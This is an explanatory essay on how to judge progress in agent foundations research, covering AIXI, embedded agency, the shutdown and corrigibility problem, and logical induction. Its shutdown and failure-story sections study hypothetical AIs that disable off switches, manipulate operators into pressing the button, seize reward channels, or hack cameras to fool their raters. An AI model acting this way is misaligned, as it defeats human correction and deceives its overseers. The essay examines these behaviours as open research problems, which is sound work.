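# Evidence of progress in agent foundations and theoretical alignment research

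## What is theoretical alignment research, and why is its progress hard to judge?

Theoretical alignment research is the part of AI safety whose main products are definitions, theorems, counterexamples and conceptual arguments. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames the problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with their user's intentions. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. A system that loyally helps a fraudster would meet the first definition but not the second. An agent that cannot reliably pursue any goal fails both, and much of the theory starts from that case.

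Most alignment research is now experimental. Researchers change the training or instructions of a trained model, such as the one behind a chatbot, and measure what it does. The finding holds for that model in those tests, but may not hold for the model the company releases six months later. Theorists study agents in general, meaning any system that learns about a world and acts in it, regardless of its code. A correct theorem stays correct when the technology changes, but it may not apply to any system that people build.

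The best-known branch of theoretical alignment research is agent foundations, the study of idealised reasoning, decision-making and goals. The name comes from a research agenda that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, released in December 2014. According to a later note in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI retitled the agenda in 2016 to distinguish it from another one on machine learning. MIRI assigned about half of its researchers' time to the machine learning agenda (*New paper*, 2016).

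The original agenda covers how to build an agent that reliably pursues its objectives, how to keep an agent correctable when its designers have made mistakes (corrigibility), and how to specify what it should value. MIRI calls the work on reliable pursuit "highly reliable agent design". The goal is complete, principled descriptions of good reasoning and decision-making. Soares and Fallenstein found most of their tractable questions in this area, under four topics.

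- Induction for agents inside the world. Induction here means forming expectations from observations. Ray Solomonoff gave an idealised account of it in 1964: a predictor receives bits from an environment one at a time, entertains every computable environment as a hypothesis, and favours the simpler ones. His predictor stands apart from the environment. For an agent that is itself a process in the world, nobody had worked out which hypotheses contain the agent, or what makes one of them simple.
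- Decision theory. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so what does it mean to ask what would happen if it took another? Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, although the copy is bound to make the same move.
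- Logical uncertainty. Someone may know every gear of a complicated machine and still not know which chute the ball will leave by, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the consequences of what it knows. MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, belongs to this topic.
- Reasoning about more capable successors, or "Vingean reflection", after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a smarter agent cannot check in advance everything its successor would do, since if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, and Gödel's theorems make that awkward for agents that rely on formal proof, because a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

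### AIXI, and agents that live in the world

The agenda's authors did not start from nothing. Marcus Hutter had proposed a complete mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, AIXI, in 2000. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and named as its major drawback that no computer can compute it. Twelve years on, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he called it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, while granting that it was more a definition than an algorithm. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write AIXI's choice of action at step $k$ as

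$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program, run on a universal computer $U$, that is a possible model of the world. The last sum includes only programs that output exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in question when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. It weights each program by its length $\ell(q)$ in bits, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The square brackets contain the total reward from now to the last step, $m$. The alternating maxima and sums mean that the agent plans to take the best action at every future step and averages over the observations and rewards it might receive. AIXI learns because programs that don't match its experience drop out of the sum.

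MIRI's researchers mainly objected that AIXI was the wrong ideal, and were not much troubled that nobody can run it. AIXI considers every computable world, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI. It interacts with the world only through its inputs and outputs, like a person playing a video game. An agent designed this way cannot represent the possibility that something in the world will damage or rewrite the program that chooses its actions. It also aims only to maximize its reward signal. Soares and Fallenstein expected very effective agents of this type to seize control of the channel that delivers the reward, since that raises the reward more reliably than doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

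Embedded agency refers to the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant explain it with two characters, Alexei, who plays a video game, and Emmy, who lives inside hers. Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything else. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a model of Emmy as big as Emmy, which would not fit in her head.

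Ordinary methods for making decisions can fail even on simple problems. In one puzzle, an agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The usual method calculates how much money the agent should expect given each action. But if the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, and the formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero.

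Agents that choose by searching for proofs can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. It takes the $5 if it proves that doing so brings more money, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement P would make P true, then it can prove P. Let P be "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". An agent that found a proof of P would take the $5. P would then be true, because the agent would get $5 and the claim about the $10 is trivially true if the agent doesn't take it. The formal system can prove that a proof of P would have this result, so it can also prove P, and the agent eventually finds that proof.

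The case that AIXI fails as a model of such agents long rested partly on an assumption. AIXI stands outside its world by definition, but the obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions and observations together, as one stream. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observe that people had only assumed this repair would fail. They tried it on a world that merely echoes each action back, and proved that for some sequence of actions the agent never becomes lastingly confident of the echo. However, an adversary has to choose those actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose them itself. They also proved that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to one lets it learn any deterministic world, even when an adversary chooses the actions. So a decade after the agenda, the simplest argument against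 the simplest repair had mixed support. Researchers are still working on better models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes a Bayesian agent that counts itself as part of the universe it predicts.

### The basic case for the work

MIRI's researchers chose their problems by asking what they would still be unable to solve if the task were far easier. MIRI (2015) imagines a computer the size of Jupiter, with factories and laboratories attached, and the single goal of making as much diamond in the universe as possible. Nobody knows how to write a program that would do this. If the goal were to maximize a reward signal from a box that the machine could not tamper with, exhaustive search would be enough. But the amount of diamond is a fact about the world, so the machine would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. AIXI, a theoretical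 agent that uses exhaustive search, cannot do this because its hypotheses are black-box programs that only output predictions. The machine would also have to keep track of diamond after discovering that atoms consist of smaller things.

The argument is roughly that if nobody can describe how an AI should reason and choose even with unlimited computing power, its designers do not yet understand what they are building. They will make mistakes, and testing may not expose them. Both MIRI documents cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator circuit. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio receiver, picking up an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that left out radio waves would never have revealed this possibility. With a system more capable than its makers, such a surprise might come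 when they can no longer correct it.

MIRI's favourite precedent for this kind of research is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a position doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer could complete that search, but every practical chess program came to rely on the concepts of trees and backtracking.

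The precedent shows that a solution in principle can come first and help, but not that one must come first. Soares and Fallenstein concede that application came before theory in many fields, but they claim that certain insights ought to come first where mistakes kill people. A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that this order was possible. He thought that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Unlimited computing power may also create problems of its own, because an exhaustive search is sure to find the plan that breaks open the reward box, while a weaker search might miss it.

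MIRI also claims in its essay that until researchers have stated a problem formally, they may be unable to tell when they are making progress. If that is right, progress is hardest to see in the early years of such a programme, for the researchers as well as their funders.

### Who does the work, and who judges it

MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It spent years mainly publicising the risks of AI and later focused mainly on theory. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded MIRI and had experts review its research. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on theory meant for trained neural networks. Newer groups such as Timaeus and Simplex start from mathematical theories of how these networks learn and predict.

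| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The Singularity Institute opens |
| 2013 | It becomes MIRI and turns to technical research |
| 2014 | MIRI releases its agenda |
| 2016 | MIRI announces logical induction; Open Philanthropy publishes its verdict |
| 2021 | Christiano founds the Alignment Research Center |
| 2024 | MIRI announces a change of strategy |

Progress in this work is hard to judge because the systems it is meant for may not exist yet. Soares and Fallenstein had in mind smarter-than-human machines that might arrive "in ten years or in one hundred". They wanted to understand precisely what problem such a system should solve and why a given practical system could be expected to solve it, but they accepted that the second had to wait until the systems existed. A reviewer could therefore check every line of a proof about an ideal agent and still have no real system to test the theorem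 on. The capable systems that companies have built since then are trained neural networks, and researchers disagree about how far the results apply to them.

Success may also take decades to show. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion 47 years after Shannon's paper. In 1955, a sceptic could have correctly said that the paper had not yet led to a program that could challenge a strong player. But this example is a poor guide to other theories, because most that have no application after ten years never find one, and during those ten years they look just like Shannon's.

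Progress is also hard to judge because few people are qualified to assess the research. In a 2013 meeting recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Holden Karnofsky, later the organisation's executive director, told MIRI's leaders, "I don't really know what you guys are doing or why." Three years later, Open Philanthropy still found few people with the right background. One of its programme officers, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and for one paper it obtained only one outside reviewer. People who know the subject also tend to know the researchers. Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on the review, had collaborated with MIRI, and the organisation asked for recent papers partly to avoid that conflict of interest. He had also thought about the topic longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about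 the work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand it better, but his optimism could also have come from sympathy with the project, and the review could not settle which explanation was right.

Academic fields usually have many researchers who can judge new work, but theoretical alignment research falls between several fields. A logician will ask whether a theorem is deep, a philosopher whether the account of rational choice is sound, and a machine-learning researcher whether the work helps to build or repair a system. A paper may disappoint all of them because it is poor, or it may disappoint them and still make progress towards its own goal. Outside interest is also a weak guide, because MIRI's agenda deliberately favours "uncrowded" questions that ordinary AI research was unlikely to take up. We would expect other researchers to neglect these questions if they were important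 but overlooked, and equally if they did not matter.

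## What would count as progress in a theory of alignment?

People who disagree about whether theoretical alignment research is making progress often agree about what it has produced but differ over what should count as progress. Some look for clearer concepts, some for theorems, and some for proposals that nobody has managed to break. Others ask whether outsiders have taken up the problems, or whether the work keeps leading to good questions. A harder test is whether the work is useful for real systems. The shutdown problem is a good case for comparing these standards because it takes only a few numbers to work through and researchers have studied it since 2010.

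### The shutdown problem

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it will achieve less of the goal once it is off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the person. To prevent this, Armstrong suggested changing the AI's goals so that it would not care whether the explosives went off.

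Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing its task and 0 if its operators shut it down first, and there is a 30% chance that they will. Its expected reward is 7. If it can disable the shutdown button by giving up 1, its expected reward rises to 9, so it disables the button. Now suppose the designers also give it 10 for shutting down. Its expected reward is then 10 whatever the operators do, and giving up any reward to interfere with the button would only leave it with less.

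The payment has to be right. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved that if it is too low, the agent will accept a cost to prevent the button press, and if it is too high, the agent will accept a cost to bring one about. An overpaid agent might even do deliberate harm so that its operators press the button. Nor does a fixed payment stay right. If the agent wins a lottery, carrying on is suddenly worth more than 10, and shutdown is a loss again. So they studied a variant of Armstrong's scheme in which the payment changes with the agent's prospects:

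$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody does}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};a]$$

Here $a$ is the agent's first action, $U_N$ is its score for normal work, and $U_S$ is its score for shutting down properly. The compensation $f(a)$ is the score the agent would have expected from carrying on, minus the score it expects for shutting down. This agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it will not give up any score just to change the chance that somebody presses it.

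Unfortunately, the agent will not give up any utility to keep the button working either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose making the machines obey the button would lower the agent's utility by 0.01, and $U_S$ is −1000 if somebody presses the button and the machines keep going. The compensation cancels that penalty, so the agent will not accept even the 0.01 loss to avoid it.

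| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses | 9.99 | 10 |
| Score for the shutdown itself | 0 | −1000 |
| Compensation | 9.99 | 1010 |
| Total if somebody presses | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent leaves the code out to save 0.01, and it would do the same if the penalty were a million.

A second flaw is that, before the button is pressed, the agent plans exactly as if nobody will ever press it. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The coin would then have landed heads in every case where the button stays unpressed, so the agent values this plan at 10, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of heads. An agent that cannot reach the button could get the same effect by committing to do something destructive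 after a bad outcome, so that people press the button for it.

Armstrong thought it natural that an AI that rewrote itself would keep its indifference, but he added that this was not automatically true. According to Soares and colleagues, a later version of his scheme keeps the agent from neglecting the button, but the agent still takes bad gambles as though it held false beliefs.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down on command, does not try to prevent or cause the command, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Nothing they tried met all these requirements, and they called the problem wide open. The Arbital entry *Utility indifference* describes several later repairs that also fail. In one, the agent plans as though the chance of a button press were fixed at 25%. If an asteroid is approaching, the agent commits to pressing the button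 if the asteroid hits, and then calculates as if a hit had become unlikely.

### Clearer concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, counted Armstrong's failed proposal as a success. He explained why in a 2016 email that Open Philanthropy saw before its reviewers had read MIRI's papers. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) includes the email. Yudkowsky wrote that people first joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the off switch, then realise that utility indifference is an open problem. Next, somebody solves it for an agent with unlimited computing power, and much later somebody finds a version that works with real machine learning. He thought that the field was taking the first of these steps, and that most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see they were open.

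MIRI uses the word "deconfusion" for replacing a vague or contradictory way of thinking about a problem with one in which people can state it and work on it. By that standard, work on the shutdown problem has gone well. Somebody who has read the 2015 paper can say which requirement a new proposal fails, and has seen a conflict between requirements that is hard to spot from the list alone. An agent that behaves exactly like a normal maximiser until somebody presses the button cannot also spend time or effort on keeping the button working. Soares and colleagues did not know how much it should spend, but pointed out that "at all costs" would also be wrong, because an agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

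Yudkowsky also predicted that the techniques people end up using would have "very simple cores". A core might take three paragraphs, and a reviewer who had not spent five years on the problem would think he could have come up with it himself. Yudkowsky took hard-looking proofs as a sign that researchers were still flailing. He compared the cores to causal models, which are simple, although Judea Pearl proved many complicated things about them. The negative results on shutdown also look simple. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* presents them as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility, with no esoteric ideas about agents. But these results explain why something fails, and Yudkowsky's prediction was about solutions.

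This standard is hard to apply from outside. A simple result may be the core of a future technique or it may be trivial, and a reviewer will be unimpressed either way. Yudkowsky himself would discount a complicated result. He wrote this before the reviews, so he was not making excuses for them, but it still makes a reviewer's lack of enthusiasm very weak evidence about whether a result is progress.

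It is also easy to mistake a clear statement of the wrong problem for understanding. The 2015 model has only a button, two scores and three time steps, and Soares and colleagues said the eventual framework would probably look nothing like it.

### Proofs and impossibility results

It is much easier to check whether somebody has proved a theorem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley narrowed the shutdown problem to three requirements: the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) states a theorem that Thornley published in 2024 about agents whose preferences are orderly in several ways. For example, if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. They also plan by working backwards from what they would choose later, and they care about tampering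 with the button only for its consequences. According to the theorem, such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

The conditions do not require the agent to have a utility function, so the theorem covers agents that the 2015 model left out. It also suggests a solution, which is to build an agent with no preference between the two cases. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the longer life if it came with one extra coin, while Thornley's agent would still have no reason to choose either.

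Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents of this kind in 2026, in small grid puzzles where the agent collects coins and can move onto a button that postpones its shutdown. Thorstad describes their two measures. Neutrality is

$$-\sum_{l}\Pr(l)\log_2\Pr(l)$$

where $l$ is the length of the game. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness compares the coins that the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

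Thorstad thinks neutral agents give up too much. If one coin is available in the short game and a hundred in the long one, a neutral agent still plays the short game half the time. It averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100, yet its usefulness score is perfect. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure departs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness", but Thornley's third requirement was competence, and these agents give up some of it.

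Thorstad also doubts that the theorem shows, as people want it to, that a dangerous AI would be hard to switch off. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The theorem is about what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and an agent that cares at all about what people want would act on that evidence.

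Soares and colleagues considered a similar reply in 2015. An AI that aims to give people inner satisfaction, but is unsure how, would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The disagreement is therefore about how badly an AI is likely to misunderstand or ignore its makers' wishes. Thorstad argues that the pessimists must show that an AI would still cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thornley's theorem does not address this.

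A theorem can be correct and still add almost nothing if its conclusion depends entirely on one assumption. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed in 2023 that, in certain unfamiliar situations, most of the goals an agent could have learned from its training would lead it to avoid shutdown. Roughly, they take each goal that favours shutdown and swap its reward for being off with its reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the new goal disfavours shutdown. When there are many such states, there are many of these new goals for each one that favours shutdown. But this matters only if the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad objects that trained models do not learn like that. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

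Nayebi (2025) states in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no single reward of the usual kind can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment where the agent can shut itself down, rewrite its own reward, and reach disasters that its reward happens to favour. He proposes scoring the agent on five things in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. He proves that the best policy in a one-round game is to wait for the human. For longer games, he gives a limit on how often an agent that has learned the scores imperfectly will break the rules.

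It is doubtful that this settles much. The top-priority score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching off, so it isn't surprising that the agent waits. The one-round game also leaves out the option of rewriting the reward, which was part of the impossibility result. Nayebi considers the remaining problem an ordinary one of learning the five scores accurately, but a sceptic would reply that the main difficulty was always getting a machine to learn what we meant.

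Three months later, Hudson wrote in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) that the existing literature did not specify any goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. Hudson's method makes a corrigible version of nearly any goal. The agent rates each action by the reward it would predict if it could block changes to its goal without losing any reward, and it does not look further ahead, so it gains nothing by actually blocking a change. This resembles utility indifference, where the agent also plans as if nobody will interfere, but Hudson claims that the new goals also discourage deliberate self-modification, and reports corrigible behaviour in grid puzzles and language models. A count of solved problems would therefore include two claimed solutions from the same year, even though Hudson did not think the first had settled the question.

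### Proposals that nobody can break

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) says he is looking for a competitive way to train neural networks for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with an AI deceiving its makers and resisting correction. He alternates between inventing a training method and inventing a story about how it fails.

In Christiano's first example, an AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out plans whose videos they rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that quietly gathers resources and hacks the cameras, so that the footage looks better than any real future could. Christiano does not know whether this would happen, but he counts it as a failure of the approach because nothing he knows rules it out.

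Stories can also fail. For a different method, he imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, then noticed that it would have to simulate its own computer, which is impossible. A version of the story with a less detailed simulation still seemed to work, so he went back to looking for a better method.

He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method he could not break. If every method failed, he would also count a general explanation of why as a success. He thought the best available evidence of safety would be convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a flaw, and he did not expect a proof. He had not yet met this standard. When a reader asked about iterated amplification, his earlier plan for using AI assistants to help people judge an AI's work, he answered that he had probably always been able to tell a story about how it might fail.

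A proposal can also survive because nobody has tried very hard to find a way it fails, or because it is vague. Christiano observes that failure stories get easier to tell as a method becomes more concrete. He also admits that his own problem statement is "incredibly imprecise", since it depends on which stories count as plausible. Computer scientists can write down the exact network of points and lines on which an algorithm is slow, but a failure story describes a whole world, which nobody can write down exactly. Christiano takes some comfort from cryptography, where researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had precise definitions of security.

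The history of the shutdown problem looks much like Christiano's method. The lottery ruled out the fixed payment, the construction machinery ruled out the adjusted one, and the asteroid ruled out the fixed probability. Christiano also rejects any method that sacrifices too much performance, so Thorstad's hundred coins would count against Thornley's agents. The proposals from 2025 have been public for little more than a year, and their survival will be meaningful only if capable people have spent that year trying to break them. So far, researchers have eliminated several ideas and have no clear survivor. Thornley's theorem partly achieves the second kind of victory, but Christiano would want an argument that covers every competitive method.

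### Uptake and new questions

Yudkowsky cared about uptake partly because he expected ideas to compete for influence over future graduate students. He thought a student who had seen even Armstrong's broken proposal would know better than to build an off switch naively.

Other researchers have taken up the shutdown problem. Thornley's 2024 paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, a mainstream philosophy journal, and Nayebi works in a machine-learning department. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, proposes AI that wants to be shut down. If such a system escaped control, it would switch itself off and do no further harm. The obvious worry, raised in 2015, is that it would manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this is less serious than it seems. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a way of testing whether AI systems accept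 shutdown, cites the 2015 paper and three of Thornley's.

Uptake shows that people find a problem interesting, but they may be wrong, or may cite a paper only to explain why their own topic matters. Thorstad's paper also counts as uptake, though he thinks the worry behind much of this literature is poorly supported.

Soares defended MIRI's choice of problems on other grounds. He described the work as tugging on loose threads to see where they lead, as scientists in many fields do. On this view, a good framework keeps leading to questions worth asking. The shutdown problem has led to several, such as what an AI should do if it receives a shutdown signal halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all its machines at once may endanger people nearby, but if it takes the building down first, parts of the AI will have to keep running for days.

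Laurent Orseau and Armstrong asked whether an agent that learns from rewards would learn to avoid interruptions, which led to a result about learning algorithms already in use. According to Arbital's summary, a Q-learning agent will not, because it values each situation by the best next step available there, whether or not somebody then interrupts it. An agent that uses Sarsa, a related algorithm, learns from what actually happened, so it may come to avoid places where people interrupt it, although a small change to the algorithm fixes this. The agents they studied could not modify themselves, so the hardest part of the shutdown problem did not arise.

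A framework can also keep producing questions about itself. One way to tell whether a question matters outside the framework is to ask whether someone who rejects the framework would still want the answer. Anyone who builds these systems would want to know how much performance to give up for a reliable off switch. Another attempted repair dealt with whether an agent can find a plan that stays optimal after it recalculates the probability that its button will be pressed, which matters mainly to people who have accepted the earlier steps.

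### Can outsiders check any of this?

Alex Altair, who works in agent foundations, titled an essay about the field *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, and that description fits the shutdown problem well. A mathematician can check the 2015 theorems in an afternoon, but the proofs have no bearing on whether the five requirements capture what we want from a correctable machine. Experiments with grid puzzles do not settle that either, because their results mainly tell us about grid puzzles. Much of the work is choosing definitions, which people judge by whether the definitions seem to bring them closer to understanding what is going on.

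The objection is that only insiders can make that judgement. They chose the problems and have spent years on them, so they would probably feel that their understanding was growing even if it were not. Soares conceded part of this in 2016. He wrote that it was very difficult to convey the reasoning behind "inchoate mathematical intuitions", and hoped that objective judgement would become easier as MIRI built up a record of solving or failing to solve problems.

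Conceptual work has been tested publicly before. Nobody can prove that Alan Turing's 1936 definition of a computable function matches the informal idea of a calculation a person could carry out by rote. Mathematicians accepted it largely because other people's quite different definitions turned out to describe the same functions. An outsider could see that agreement without sharing anyone's intuitions.

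Definitions of corrigibility have not converged in this way. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that never tries to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops that requirement, since an AI that is about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it. Goldstein and Robinson make shutdown the agent's goal. Thornley's three requirements leave out successor agents, the case in which utility indifference failed. In 2023, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed another set of conditions, including human vigilance, that together guarantee the human benefits overall. Nayebi proves that the 2015 requirements from Soares and colleagues do not guarantee this, because an agent can meet the ones that apply in a one-round game and still leave people worse off.

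## What did logical induction establish?

Supporters of agent foundations most often cite logical induction as the field's best result. It is a method for assigning probabilities to statements that proof or calculation could settle but has not yet settled. Researchers have been proposing requirements for such a method since at least 1950, and a single definition turned out to imply most of them. By contrast, researchers have proposed many definitions of a correctable machine, and those definitions do not agree.

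### Why ordinary probability theory fails

For someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of π, about 10% seems like the right probability that it is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to show that such an answer is inconsistent with probability theory. One law of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner that obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the reasoner must be certain that it is not a 7. The same law requires every provable statement to have probability 1, however hard the proof is.

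Probability theory handles other kinds of uncertainty well. A reasoner has to look to find out how a hidden coin landed, and Bayes' theorem gives a rule for revising its beliefs afterwards. A reasoner can also change its mind about π by thinking longer, but probability theory has no matching rule for revising beliefs this way.

The usual argument for the laws of probability has the same gap. A bookmaker can offer a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is sure to take money from anyone whose probabilities break the laws. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take money from anyone who hasn't, so a reasoner would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every bookmaker.

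### Two partial methods

An obvious fix is to let a program revise its probabilities as it proves more, and to require only that they obey the laws of probability in the limit. Abram Demski published an algorithm of this kind in 2012. But a program could meet this requirement and still give a statement absurd probabilities until it finds the proof. Such probabilities would not help a programmer who wants to know which of two sorting methods will be faster on some data without running both.

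MIRI released two better methods in April 2016. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) wanted a program to notice patterns in what is provable before it has the proofs. For example, a fast program might list statements in groups of three, where exactly one statement in each group is provably true. "Fast" means that the time to reach the nth group grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³. An inductively coherent reasoner's probabilities for the nth group must approach a total of 1 as n grows, even if the proofs get longer too quickly for anyone to keep up. It follows that if a fast program lists only theorems, their probabilities must approach 1.

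Their algorithm runs randomly chosen programs, favouring short ones, and treats the output of each as a list of claims about mathematics. It accepts a program's claims unless it finds a contradiction with those it has already accepted. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims. Garrabrant and colleagues admitted that they had no reason to expect the algorithm to give a distant digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7. It rejects claims only when it finds a contradiction, and until somebody calculates the digit, it may find none with either answer.

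The other method handles frequencies. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) treats the problem as forecasting. A program is given the results of small calculations and predicts the results of larger ones. Forecasting algorithms usually follow whichever adviser has the smallest total error so far, but this can fail when results take longer and longer to arrive.

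Suppose the advisers predict one coin toss once, the next toss ten times, the next a hundred times, and so on, and learn how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The best policy is always to say 50%. Under squared error, an adviser who does this has an average loss of 0.25 per prediction. An adviser who always says "heads" does worse on average. But the latest toss accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions so far, so whenever it lands heads, the average loss of the adviser who always says "heads" drops to 0.1 or less, and that adviser looks like the better one.

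Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm, EvOp, compares two advisers only on predictions they made after learning the result of the previous prediction in the comparison, so each coin counts once. If an adviser makes the best possible predictions on a series of questions, EvOp's predictions converge to that adviser's. But long delays leave few usable comparisons, and the three researchers considered their limits on how long EvOp might take to be very weak. They also had no reason to expect that EvOp's probabilities for a statement and its negation would add up to 1.

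MIRI wrote in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), its announcement of both papers, that the two solutions "appear quite difficult to reconcile". The methods conflicted, but MIRI did not prove that the goals did. The inductively coherent algorithm throws out contradictory claims but never scores a forecast, so it does not use the fact that a tenth of similar claims were true. EvOp scores forecasts but has no step that compares its answers to related questions with one another.

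### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction, which MIRI announced less than five months later, does both jobs. Each day, a reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every statement and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a 30% probability. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs, and by day n it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

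The traders in this market are computer programs. On day n, a trader has an amount of time polynomial in n to write instructions for what to buy and sell at any given prices. The exact time limit is not crucial to the definition, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work. To decide whether a trader is beating the market, Garrabrant and colleagues look at all the values that its holdings could have:

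$$\left\{\,W\!\left(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\right)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\in PC(D_n)\right\}$$

$T_i$ is everything the trader bought and sold on day $i$, including the cash it paid or received. $D_n$ is the set of statements with published proofs by day $n$. Each $W$ assigns true or false to every statement, consistent with $D_n$ and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if this set has a lower limit but no upper limit, meaning that the trader's possible losses are bounded but its possible profits are not. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader exploits.

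If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. The most it could lose is the fixed sum it spends before the proof appears, and after that it gains 50 cents a day. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but do not settle either A or B alone. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 together, and at least one set of shares must be worth $10.

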